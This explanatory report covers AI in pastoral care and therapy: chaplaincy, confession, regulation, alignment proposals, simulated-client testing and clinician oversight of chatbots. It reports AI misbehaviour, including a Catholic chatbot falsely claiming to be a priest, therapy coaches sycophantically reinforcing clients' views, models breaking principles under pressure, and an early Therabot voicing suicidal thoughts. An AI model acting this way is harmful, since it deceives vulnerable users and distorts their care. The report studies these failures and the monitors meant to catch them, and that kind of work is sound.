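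In *Artificial pastoral care*, Stoddart (2023) argues that Christian carers embrace their own mortality as part of being humans who care. He rejects the transhumanist claim that a mind could run equally well on any physical material, and he distinguishes judgement, which people exercise together, from calculating probabilities. He therefore rules out artificial care but allows for AI-assisted care. He particularly fears that people will use the technology to escape a duty to care for one another.

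Warmenhoven, Aartsen and Notermans (2026), who work in spiritual care at a Dutch university hospital, reach a similar position from practice in *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care*. In December 2025 they gave four AI models a common situation, in which someone keeps watch beside a dying father and doesn't know what to do. The models did relatively well at giving information, reassuring the person and treating mixed feelings as normal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described itself as moving a little closer, which a program on a screen cannot do. The chaplains thought that the models treated the vigil as a problem to solve and lacked the skill to choose the right text for the right moment. They also stressed that the models would never die and had never sat at such a bedside.

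Only the point about mortality would hold however much the technology improves. The test was small, used one scenario and had no human chaplain for comparison, and newer models may choose their texts better. But it is unclear how much mortality contributes to good care, since bad chaplains are mortal too. A young chaplain who has never lost anyone can still comfort a widow, perhaps because she knows that the chaplain will face death too. If so, the comfort depends partly on what the widow believes about her listener, and a chatbot passed off as human could exploit that belief.

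Warmenhoven and colleagues end with the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished an "I-thou" relation, in which one being meets another fully, from an "I-it" relation to a thing. They leave open whether a person could have an I-thou relation with an AI. Buber's view makes their own case harder to defend, because he thought such a relation was possible with a tree. A tree has no existential crises, so a chatbot's lack of them can't be enough to rule out an I-thou relation with it.

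Jewish law suggests another human who can't be replaced, the person who was wronged. According to the Mishnah, the early rabbinic code, the Day of Atonement does not atone for a wrong against another person until the wrongdoer has appeased that person. A rabbi can't grant forgiveness on that person's behalf. If Dana had wronged her sister, an app might help her write the apology, but only her sister could accept it.

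In Islam, too, people repent directly to God, without a priest who absolves them, so the question of what AI may do arises mainly over guidance. A mufti gives opinions on religious law, and the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya taught that these opinions should vary with time, place, custom, intention and circumstance. That is a reason to have someone who can question the person asking. But the argument rests on the need to know that person's situation, so it may not apply to simple questions. Dubai's religious authority launched an automated fatwa service in 2019 that began with routine questions about prayer.

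Buddhists at the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto went further in the same year by installing Mindar, a robot in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, to preach on the Heart Sutra. Tensho Goto, a priest there, thought it an advantage that the robot would never die and could keep developing, which is almost the reverse of Stoddart's view. Mindar delivered a prepared sermon and did not counsel anyone, and one temple can't represent Buddhism any more than one jurist can represent Islam. But a hospital that bases its chaplaincy policy on shared mortality should not assume that every tradition gives mortality the same weight.

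### Sacraments and the case of Father Justin

Some religious acts count only when certain people perform them. In Catholic law, only a priest can absolve someone in confession, and he needs the Church's authorisation to do so. A program could not absolve anyone, even if it recited the words perfectly.

In April 2024, the American group Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", an AI character in clerical dress, to answer questions about the faith. The character told users that it was a real priest, acted as if it were hearing a confession, and accepted the idea of baptising a baby in the sports drink Gatorade. Within days, after widespread criticism, Catholic Answers removed the title and collar and kept the character as "Justin", a lay theologian.

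The change dealt with the app's false claim to be a priest, but did not by itself improve its answers about baptism. *Antiqua et Nova* later condemned such claims in general terms, saying that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person. The two faults need different overseers. Anyone can check whether an app presents itself as a priest, but noticing a subtle error about a sacrament takes training in doctrine, and a believer might act on that error for years. A health regulator would not record either fault as a harm.

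The Church requires a priest to be present, to decide and to speak when giving absolution, so ordinary human-in-the-loop review can't make an AI absolution valid. Even if a priest in his office read and approved each one, the penitent would not have confessed to him in the way the Church requires. The Vatican's communications council wrote in 2002 that there are no sacraments on the internet, so even a priest on a video call can't give one.

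Many Protestants believe that forgiveness comes directly from God and that any Christian may assure another of it. For them, an app that recites a biblical promise of forgiveness may be a poor substitute for a friend, but it is not a counterfeit sacrament. The Delphi panel's final round had 35 mainline Protestants and seven Catholics, which may be one reason its members disagreed about whether AI rituals are invalid. Much of hospital chaplains' work falls outside these rules. When parents who belong to no church ask for a blessing for a stillborn baby, no religious law determines who may give it. In that case, the reason to send a human is that the parents should not be alone.

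### The seal of confession and clergy privilege

A Catholic priest may never reveal what a penitent tells him in confession. This rule, the seal of confession, has no exception for a planned murder, child abuse or a court order. A priest who breaks it directly is automatically excommunicated. A priest also may not use what he has heard to the penitent's disadvantage, even if nobody could find out.

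Church law separately makes it an offence to record a confession with a technical device, and a cleric who does so can lose his clerical status. An AI scribe therefore cannot be used in the confessional, even with the penitent's consent.

A clinic can audit a sample of its AI conversations, but the seal of confession forbids anyone to review what a penitent says. If an AI tool were used in confession, checking its conversations would break the seal, and not checking them would leave the tool unsupervised. The Church allows no such tool, which is the only position consistent with its own premises.

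A priest who wants advice about a hard confession can ask a more experienced priest, as long as nothing he says could identify the penitent. Asking a chatbot is riskier than it looks, because the prompt is linked to his account and the time he sent it. If the only priest in a village asks on Saturday evening about a pharmacist who steals morphine, he has effectively identified the man.

Clergy privilege, the counterpart of the therapist's privilege, is a rule of civil law, separate from the seal of confession. Every American state has some version of it, but states differ on who may claim it and what it covers. California protects a confidential communication to a member of the clergy whose church requires secrecy, provided the penitent knows of no third person present.

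Suppose Dana's pastor uses an AI scribe while she tells him about the night her mother died. In a later lawsuit, the other side might argue that the conversation wasn't confidential because Dana knew an outside company was listening. Her lawyer would reply that the scribe is equipment, like a hearing aid, not a person. Courts do not appear to have settled this. The pastor could avoid the dispute by not recording the conversation.

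Her position is weaker still with a faith chatbot, because no member of the clergy is involved. Fuller acknowledges that the designers in the suspended nurse project could protect confidentiality technically, but encryption only keeps outsiders from reading a conversation. It doesn't give anyone the right to refuse when a court asks for that conversation. A church that ran its own chatbot would face the same uncertainty as a clinic with a between-session tool.

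Users may not notice the difference, particularly if the setting suggests secrecy. In 2024 a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, installed an AI Jesus in its confessional booth as an experiment for about two months. The organisers stressed that it was not for confession and warned visitors not to reveal personal information. About two-thirds of the visitors who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. They were a self-selected group, but their answers make it plausible that some people would reveal more than they should in such a place.

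Secrecy can also leave people in danger. If a man tells ChatGPT that he intends to shoot his brother, OpenAI's staff may inform the police. A priest who hears this in confession can plead with him, and can withhold absolution while he still means to do it, but can't warn the brother. Critics of the seal of confession think this is indefensible, especially in cases of child abuse. In 2025 Washington State passed a law that would have required priests to report abuse they learned of in confession, but a federal judge blocked that requirement and the state later agreed not to enforce it. Defenders of the seal reply that without it, abusers would say nothing to the priest, who would lose the chance to urge them to turn themselves in. Good evidence on either claim is hard to get because nobody may study what people say in confession.

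### Who oversees the pastor?

Illinois exempts religious counselling from its legal limits on AI in therapy, so any oversight of AI in religious counselling has to come from outside that law.

Hospital chaplains work under the most oversight. Their employer chooses the software, health privacy law covers the patient's record, and many hospitals expect certification from a professional body. One such body in the United States, the Association of Professional Chaplains (APC), has published ethical guidelines on AI for people applying for certification. It has also set up a task force, ETHOS, to develop guidance on good practice, as the Delphi researchers report. The APC ETHOS Project's *Artificial Intelligence Vocabulary for Chaplains* (2026), an early product of this work, explains terms such as "algorithm" and relates each to chaplaincy, for example to a tool that flags a patient's level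 of risk. The glossary isn't binding, but chaplains need to know that a program has ranked their patients before they can ask which ones it ranked last.

Parish clergy have less guidance. In Britain, the AI Christian Partnership and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion worked together on guidelines for church leaders, which the Partnership published after a pilot in churches of four denominations. Under the guidelines, as reported in Christian Today's *New guidance published to help churches use AI wisely*, churches should treat AI "as an intern, not an expert", have a human check whatever it produces, and use it mainly to criticise or refine work a person has already begun. The last recommendation has some support from research on diagnosis, in which forming a view first partly protected people against bad advice. The comparison with an intern is less apt for pastoral secrets.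 A vicar would tell a new intern about a couple's marriage only after making sure the intern would keep it confidential.

The voluntary guidelines include a template statement that a church can adapt to explain its position on AI. Churches need such statements because many church leaders already use AI for writing and communication, but relatively few churches have a formal policy, according to research by Barna and Pushpay cited in Christian Today.

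Who oversees a pastor's use of AI depends on how the church governs itself. A Catholic bishop can forbid his priests to put parishioners' details into a chatbot. In an independent congregation, the elders or members would have to make that rule, and they may not know the pastor uses AI unless he tells them. A freelance spiritual director may not be accountable to anyone.

Data protection law in Europe and the United Kingdom fills part of the gap by treating religious belief as sensitive information. A special provision lets churches process such data about their members, but only if they do not disclose it outside the church without consent. A pastor who pastes a parishioner's email into an ordinary chatbot account could well break that condition, and the parishioner can complain to the data protection authority. In the United States, federal health privacy law generally does not apply to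 churches.

American courts are also reluctant to judge pastoral advice. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a mental health professional, although it had earlier ruled in *Tarasoff* that therapists have a duty to protect potential victims. The *Nally* ruling respects religious freedom and protects volunteers and clergy from being held to a standard they weren't trained to meet. It also means that a bereaved family could find it hard to hold a pastor accountable for following a chatbot's advice when he should have called for help.

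The church is therefore often the only body that can act before something goes wrong. It cannot read a sample of pastoral conversations, as a clinic might, without destroying people's trust in their pastor. But it can ask the pastor which tools he or she uses and what information goes into them, read the contracts, and have someone with theological training test a faith chatbot with invented questions before recommending it. It can also tell members whether AI plays any part in their care and name someone other than the pastor they can complain to.

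## Who decides how a tool will behave before it is released?

A church can test a faith chatbot and decide not to recommend it, but it usually can't change how the chatbot answers, because the developer settled most of that months earlier. The same is true of clinical tools. Suppose Dana's clinic gives her a tool to use between sessions, and she tells it that she heard her dead mother call her name from the kitchen. Many bereaved people have such experiences, which are usually harmless. The tool might tell her so and ask what it was like. Or it might treat the voice as a possible sign of psychosis, show a crisis number and alert the clinic. Its response depends on instructions, training examples and test results that somebody accepted before Dana opened the app.

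### Decisions about clients nobody has met

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it could mean for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool may discuss | The underlying model's maker sets the outer limits, and the app's developer narrows them | Whether it will talk about her drinking |
| When it must stop or hand over | The app's developer, often on legal advice | Whether the chat continues after she mentions dying |
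| What counts as a good answer | The model's maker, through training, and the developer, through instructions and tests | Whether it comforts her or questions her |
| How sensitive the risk detector is | The developer, sometimes with settings for the clinic | Whether anyone phones her, and how many other people get a needless call |

The table lists two companies because most therapy apps run on a language model that another firm trained. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers limited visibility into these models a risk of generative medical devices. An app's developer may not know which answers the supplier rewarded in training. If the supplier updates the model, the app's answers can change without anyone at the app company deciding to change them.

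Clinicians often advise on how a tool should behave but don't control the decision. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's handling of distress, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's actual ones. The company still decided what to release. The chaplains who objected to AI avatars for trauma nurses had more influence, in effect a veto, because their questions led to the project's suspension.

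If grief counsellors, chaplains and bereaved clients all had a vote on how a tool that detects psychosis should behave, each could correct a mistake that the others had missed. A grief counsellor would probably stop the tool from treating every report of a dead parent's voice as psychosis. A chaplain might add that it shouldn't explain the voice away if a client believes her mother was there. Bereaved clients might say that they would never mention the voice again if doing so set off an alert.

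Vetoes mostly remove possible replies. If a lawyer, a psychologist and a chaplain can each veto any reply they find risky, the tool may end up answering every question about death with only a helpline number. It therefore seems sensible to limit vetoes to the release itself and a few plainly dangerous behaviours, and to settle the rest by discussion.

Clients usually have the least say, but developers could give them more. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues trained a model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. It showed less social bias than a model trained on rules the AI company Anthropic had written, and performed about as well on other tests. But the participants were members of the public setting rules for a general chatbot, and people who have been suicidal might want different rules for a therapy tool.

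### The alignment plausibility proposal

In *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), Williams, Zannone and Mateen, researchers at the global health organisation PATH, propose a way to make such choices visible. They start from the reasons people trust a human therapist: she follows a professional code, trains for years to apply it, and has a supervisor who looks at her work. They want developers to demonstrate an equivalent of each.

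The developer would begin by stating the tool's values in clinical terms. AI companies already set out general values for their models in documents often called constitutions, but Williams and colleagues think these are too vague for therapy. Suppose a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot for the sixth time tonight whether an unwashed cup could have poisoned his daughter. A helpful assistant would tell him no again. Many therapists would stop reassuring him, because each reassurance leads to more doubt. A general instruction to care about users' wellbeing doesn't specify that a model should withhold reassurance in this case, or gently question a distorted belief when agreeing would be more pleasant. The researchers argue that without specific guidance, models default to ordinary helpfulness. They point out that leading models remain sycophantic even though their makers have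 committed to preventing it.

Their alternative is a clinical constitution, which the professions would write with the help of people who have lived with mental illness. It would set a minimum standard of behaviour but leave room for different schools of therapy and different cultures.

Developers then train the model to follow those values. In a method called constitutional AI, a model drafts alternative answers to a message, and a judging model picks the one that better fits the constitution. Developers train another program, the reward model, to predict these picks, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. If the judging model tends to pick warm, agreeable answers, the chatbot can learn the same tendency, even if the constitution is well written. Williams and colleagues warn that in such a system "alignment is effectively supervising itself". They want clinicians to inform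 the ratings, and developers to reward answers that challenge the user when a therapist would and to take measurements after each stage of training.

The last part of the proposal is oversight modelled on clinical supervision. Reviewers would follow how conversations develop over weeks, looking for growing dependence or for beliefs that the chatbot keeps reinforcing. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect either. When reviewers found a problem, the developer would revise the constitution or the training. All this would happen after release, but the developer would have to design it beforehand.

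The developer would then combine everything into a written case for one product, covering a defined use and group of people. The researchers illustrate this with an invented therapy product, TheraGPT. They named their standard after biological plausibility, the argument that a medical product works through a known causal pathway. A developer can't claim that a therapy chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply, and filters miss harms that develop slowly. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers must show the tool can be trusted to behave well even when nothing stops it from behaving badly.

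No trial has yet compared tools built this way with others, so this remains an argument. The researchers concede that the science of measuring alignment is much less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility. They still want regulators to adopt the standard now, partly to push developers to build the missing methods.

An AI tool could follow an excellent clinical constitution and still leave its users no better off. Psychotherapy has had a similar problem. Many services used to offer people a single debriefing session soon after a trauma. Trained staff delivered the sessions, which fitted professional values and had a rationale that seemed obvious. In 2002, Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed the trials for the Cochrane Collaboration and found no evidence that debriefing prevented post-traumatic stress disorder. In one trial, people who had received it were more likely to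 have the disorder a year later. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence before and after an AI tool's release, but chiefly evidence that the tool keeps to its stated values, and they leave the choice of measures largely to the developer. A regulator would still need trials that measure whether clients recover.

The comparison with supervision has problems too. Williams and colleagues call clinical supervision universal, but many licensed psychologists in the United States practise without it. In *Does Psychotherapy Supervision Contribute to Patient Outcomes?* (2011), Watkins reviewed thirty years of research and could not conclude that supervision improves patient outcomes.

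Even so, writing the values down would be useful by itself, because people could then dispute them. If a clinical constitution stated that hearing a dead parent's voice is usually part of grief, Dana's counsellor could read that line before her clinic bought the tool, and object if she disagreed.

### Testing on invented clients

Developers first test a new tool on simulated suicidal people, because starting with real ones would be irresponsible. A clinician might write a profile of a recently divorced man who owns a gun and will mention the gun only if asked. A language model then plays him for twenty or thirty messages while the tool replies.

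In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 conversations between nine consumer chatbots and simulated users with 30 profiles, and scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk. Risk tended to build up over several turns instead of appearing suddenly, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed much of it. Newer models did better, though not perfectly.

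Clinicians then score the conversations, usually with a rubric, a scoring guide that might cover whether the tool detected the danger, asked about it and directed the person to human help. Several clinicians score the same conversations separately, and the developer checks how far they agree. An AI judge then scores those conversations with the same rubric. If its scores match the clinicians' well enough, it can score thousands more conversations each time the developer changes the tool, which is more than any clinical team could manage.

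Bentley and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure in *VERA-MH*, a project of the mental health company Spring Health. Licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide risk. Their agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. A consensus smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than one clinician's ratings, so the higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician.

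Jafari and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. Three psychiatrists independently scored AI replies with a shared rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. They differed most over replies about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they were working from coherent but incompatible approaches, which gave priority to safety, to keeping the person engaged, or to cultural context.

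OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because they are not corrected for chance. In the same October 2025 report, the company said that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. If two clinicians each approve 80% of replies at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Actual agreement of 75% would then give a corrected score of only 0.22, from (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68). If they each approved half the replies, the same 75% would give a score of 0.5.

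The gap between 0.77 and 0.295 is probably due partly to differences in what the raters had to judge. Two clinicians may well disagree about whether a chatbot gave out a crisis number at the right moment, but seldom about whether it gave one out. A developer can therefore raise agreement by asking narrower questions, but those questions may leave out what mattered most to the client.

The kind of disagreement Jafari and colleagues found also makes average scores misleading. When Dana types that she can't see the point of any of it, one psychiatrist might give 5 out of 5 to a reply that offers a crisis number at once and 1 to a reply that first asks what happened today. Another might reverse the scores. Both replies would then average 3, so the developer couldn't use the averages to choose between them. It would be more honest to pick one approach, record who picked it and tell clinics, so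 that a service with a different approach can choose another tool. An AI judge trained to match the average would hide the disagreement and apply the result to everyone.

### What regulators ask for

Outside approval could make developers justify all these choices, but few tools that talk to clients have been through it. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in late September 2026, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition.

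The FDA asked its digital health advisory committee about such products in November 2025. The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members wanted a health professional to evaluate the patient thoroughly before prescribing it, including for substance use. That evaluation might have revealed Dana's drinking. They also wanted the patient and the professional to have a plan in case symptoms got worse. Members discussed giving the prescriber information about how the patient used the chatbot, but the summary mentions no proposal that anyone approve its replies.

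The committee also considered a version that would diagnose and treat depression with no professional involved. Members were more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe ones. They suggested that trials might need to show that the autonomous tool performs as well as one with human involvement, much as Greely proposes. They also doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, was a good comparison. The committee's advice is not binding, and the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available generative tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

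In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in all branches of medicine. Mintz describes a possible framework in the paper that would rate a tool's risk by how independently it acts and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

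The paper also raises the idea of assessing tools somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, with tests of knowledge, safety and communication followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. Examiners can test a trainee on a few cases because someone who handles those well will usually handle similar ones well. But language models are less predictable, and in the pressure tests by Wang and colleagues they sometimes broke principles they had followed at first.

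According to Mintz, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about tools before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of samples. Patients would get new tools sooner, but the earliest users would carry more of the risk. Some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA's paper sets no rules, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

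Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA may temporarily choose not to enforce certain requirements for selected American manufacturers while they collect data on real patients. These requirements can include authorisation before marketing and, in some cases, the rules on informed consent and ethics review. The device must be intended for use alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, and it must not pose a potential for serious risk. Eligible conditions include depression and anxiety. The FDA expects participants to apply for full authorisation eventually.

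In August 2026 Limbic announced that the FDA had selected its service Unpacked for the pilot. An AI voice agent conducts scheduled cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by telephone with patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. By the company's account, licensed clinicians review patients' progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. This is human-on-the-loop therapy, and patients can receive it before the FDA has judged whether it works. Depressed people can become suicidal, so the argument that the risk is acceptable depends heavily on those clinicians. State law also continues to apply when the FDA chooses not to enforce its own rules. A licensed professional in Illinois would appear to break that state's Act by letting the voice agent treat her clients.

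Britain may adopt its own form of staged release. A national commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) reported on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares its main proposal to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed safely. Monitoring would continue for as long as the tool was in use. The commission found public support, but it was conditional on meaningful human oversight, among other things. The commission's recommendations have no legal force, and the government has not yet responded.

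At present, many British tools face little outside scrutiny. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's concern that manufacturers place many of their own AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and that some of these may need more oversight before use. The MHRA does not regulate AI scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician to review. A scribe that tends to omit remarks about drinking could therefore reach a British clinic without the regulator testing it, and the main safeguard would be the counsellor's reading of the note.

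British counselling bodies have tried to influence the new rules. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) says the recommendations reflect many of its points, though much of the report concerns physical health. NCPS asked the MHRA to pay attention to tools whose potential for harm is "less visible" as well as those with greater potential for harm. That would cover the slow harms that worry Williams and colleagues, which a regulator could easily miss if it counted only emergencies.

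Australia has taken a firmer position on general chatbots. According to Williams and colleagues, its Therapeutic Goods Administration says that a general-purpose AI system may count as a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. Developers must then either prevent users from seeking health support through it or show that it is safe for that use. In their account, the regulator does not prescribe a particular role for a clinician. Proving safety would be expensive, so some companies might prefer to block these conversations, even for people who have no counsellor.

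## How is oversight run once clients are using the tool?

Tests before release cover only the conversations that testers thought of. Once clients are using the tool, the people who run it have to find out how it behaves and correct it without taking it offline. The most detailed public account of this work comes from Grow Therapy, whose clients can talk to an AI coach between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 of these conversations over ten months.

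Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. The paper is useful evidence of how such a system runs, but without a comparison group it can't show that clients were safer than they would have been under another arrangement.

### Grow Therapy's three layers

The first layer of oversight is in place before a client opens the app. Psychologists wrote instructions that limit the tool to coaching clients as they reflect and practise skills from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and similar treatments. The tool must not diagnose, change a treatment plan, recommend medication, guide someone through traumatic memories or handle a crisis, and it refers those matters to the therapist.

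Coaching can be hard to distinguish from therapy. In one mock conversation in the paper, a student feels that any grade below an A is total failure, and the coach asks what getting a B would mean about them. The automated evaluator rates the coach favorably both for using cognitive restructuring, a central technique of CBT, and for leaving therapy to the therapist. Under the Illinois Act, the exchange might still count as therapy, because the Act considers what an exchange is meant to do.

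Grow tests each new version of the coach on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more than his prescribed dose. Other tests check whether the coach can be tricked out of its role or treats ordinary distress as an emergency. If a version passes, Grow tests it on real clients, comparing it with the current version on quality, safety, and changes in clients' mood and progress. The paper doesn't mention telling clients or their therapists which version the client has.

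The second layer works during the conversation. Each message goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other looks only for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the tool checks on the client, for instance by asking whether she feels safe at home. If it is serious, the tool pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line number and alerts the therapist through the online portal.

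The therapist can read her clients' conversations with the coach. She can switch the coach off for one client or for all of them, and after a safety pause she decides whether to restore it. The paper mentions no way for her to adjust the alerts' sensitivity.

According to a table in the paper, clinicians design the safety protocols in this second layer and the system executes them, so no clinician has to be awake at the time. If Dana's clinic used this coach, her chat would probably have stopped at 1:40 on Sunday morning and the crisis number would have appeared. An alert would have waited in the portal, and the coach would have stayed closed, until her counsellor logged in. That is reasonable for a tool that isn't meant to handle crises, but it would have left Dana alone with a phone number. Scult and colleagues don't report how many alerts the system sent or how quickly therapists responded.

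In the third layer, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset, giving priority to safety events, reading more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and adding a random sample of unflagged ones. They report their findings to the engineers, who may change the coach's instructions, the alert thresholds or the scoring.

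By this automated scoring, clients sounded more positive or hopeful at the end than at the start in 61.9% of conversations. That is weak evidence of benefit, because people may cheer up after talking to almost anyone. A coach that flattered its users would probably do well on this measure.

### Two faults that reviewers found

Clinicians reading the conversations noticed that the safety model was interrupting clients who described panic-like symptoms, such as a racing heart, and sending them to crisis services. Grow adjusted the thresholds. It reports fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger, but gives no figures for either. The second claim is much harder to establish because real danger is rare, so it would take many conversations to detect a small loss.

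The other fault was sycophancy. When clients complained about a friend or relative, the coach tended to accept and reinforce their version instead of helping them look at their own part in the quarrel. In a mock conversation from the paper, a client is angry with a friend who has bipolar disorder, and within a few replies the coach calls the friendship unhealthy and suggests some distance. The client might lose a friend as a result, even though no single message would trigger a danger alert.

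Grow traced the sycophancy partly to the coach's memory. The more of the earlier conversation the model was given, the more it mirrored the client's view. When the engineers gave it less, its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved, though the paper doesn't report by how much.

A shorter memory could make a chatbot miss signs of risk, judging by an audit of another product. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the separate safety classifier didn't react, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources. A model that could no longer see the explanation would have had little chance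 of recognising the code.

### What the second model misses

Like Grow, Ash uses one model to talk with users and a separate safety classifier to screen for suicide and self-harm. The researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them.

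The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all of those were real cases, it missed about 15% of the real cases in the flagged group (80 of 536). The chatbot still gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations. The other three all involved self-harm.

That is reassuring for Ash's users, but less so for a therapist who relies on alerts. In Grow's design, the alert depends on the safety model. If that model misses a disclosure, the coach may still answer well and urge the client to seek help, but the therapist won't see the disclosure unless she happens to read the conversation.

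The audit also shows how staffing can determine the threshold for human review. In the September 2025 batch, clinicians reviewed a conversation if the judge had flagged it in at least one of its four readings. For December, the researchers raised the threshold to three of the four because there were more flagged conversations than clinicians could sustainably read. The September results gave some support for the change. Among the 318 conversations with only one or two flags, clinicians found none in which someone at risk had gone without crisis resources.

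### Can clinicians read everything?

Scult and colleagues argue that clinician review of every output fails at scale and may make clients less safe. They are right that requiring a clinician to approve each reply before the client sees it would ruin a live chat. The case against having clinicians read every conversation afterwards is weaker.

If each conversation took, say, five minutes to read, reading all 352,649 would take about 29,400 hours, or ten months for some 18 full-time reviewers. A 5% sample would take about 1,470 hours, which one full-time reviewer could finish in the same period. Reading everything would be expensive and dull for a central team. The researchers cite classic vigilance experiments in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

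Each reader has less to review if therapists read only their own clients' conversations. More than half of Grow's 25,000 or so therapists have at least one client who uses the coach, so each would have an average of at most about 28 conversations to read over the ten months, or fewer than three a month. At five minutes each, that would take roughly 14 minutes a month. Research on people who watch a display for hours has little relevance to a therapist reading three conversations by people she knows. She is also better placed than a stranger to see what is wrong.

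Therapists with several heavy users would have more to read than the average, and someone would have to pay for the time. The therapist would also read each conversation only after it had happened, and she would see too few to recognise a pattern. If a fault affects 1 conversation in 1,000, there is about a 3% chance that it appears among her 28, and if it does, she may take it for a one-off. Her reading would protect her own clients, but Grow would still need people to review conversations across all clients.

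Scult and colleagues did not compare full review with their selective method, so their claim that full review may reduce safety is an inference from other kinds of work.

### What a sample can find

Random sampling takes far more reviews to find a rare fault than a common one. If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random reviews include at least one affected conversation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table again uses five minutes per review.

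| Random reviews | Hours | Fault in 1 of 100 | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 250 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 17,632 (5% of Grow's total) | 1,470 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 83% |

A fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations would have affected about 35 of Grow's. That might be tolerable if the fault were clumsy advice about sleep, but not if it were encouragement to self-harm.

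The percentages are also too optimistic, because they are calculated as if a reviewer recognises the fault every time she sees it. If she recognises it half the time, the chance of finding the 1-in-1,000 fault in 3,000 reviews is 78%. Experiments on automation bias suggest that she may recognise it even less often if the screen already shows a good automated score.

The Ash audit included a random sample of 600 conversations, which clinicians read without seeing the software's classifications. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the chatbot failed in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved any such risk, so the chatbot could have failed in about half of those and still been within that limit. Stamatis and colleagues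 acknowledge that a sample of this size could miss rare but serious failures.

Reading flagged conversations first is more efficient. At Grow, human reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the automated evaluator had flagged as in unflagged ones. Even so, most of the poor conversations could be unflagged. If the evaluator flagged one conversation in ten, the flagged group would contain only 31% of the poor ones at that ratio. The evaluator would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones. Grow doesn't publish the share it flags or the size of its random sample of unflagged conversations.

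### Closer supervision in the Therabot trial

The team behind Therabot checked every message in its 2025 trial. The Mental Elf reports in *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* that trained staff reviewed all of the chatbot's replies after they were sent, and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, one of the lead researchers, personally monitored all the messages, with participants' consent. This was still human-on-the-loop oversight, because nobody approved the replies before participants read them.

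The researchers had reason to be careful. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that an early version of their chatbot expressed suicidal thoughts of its own and that another kept blaming users' problems on their parents.

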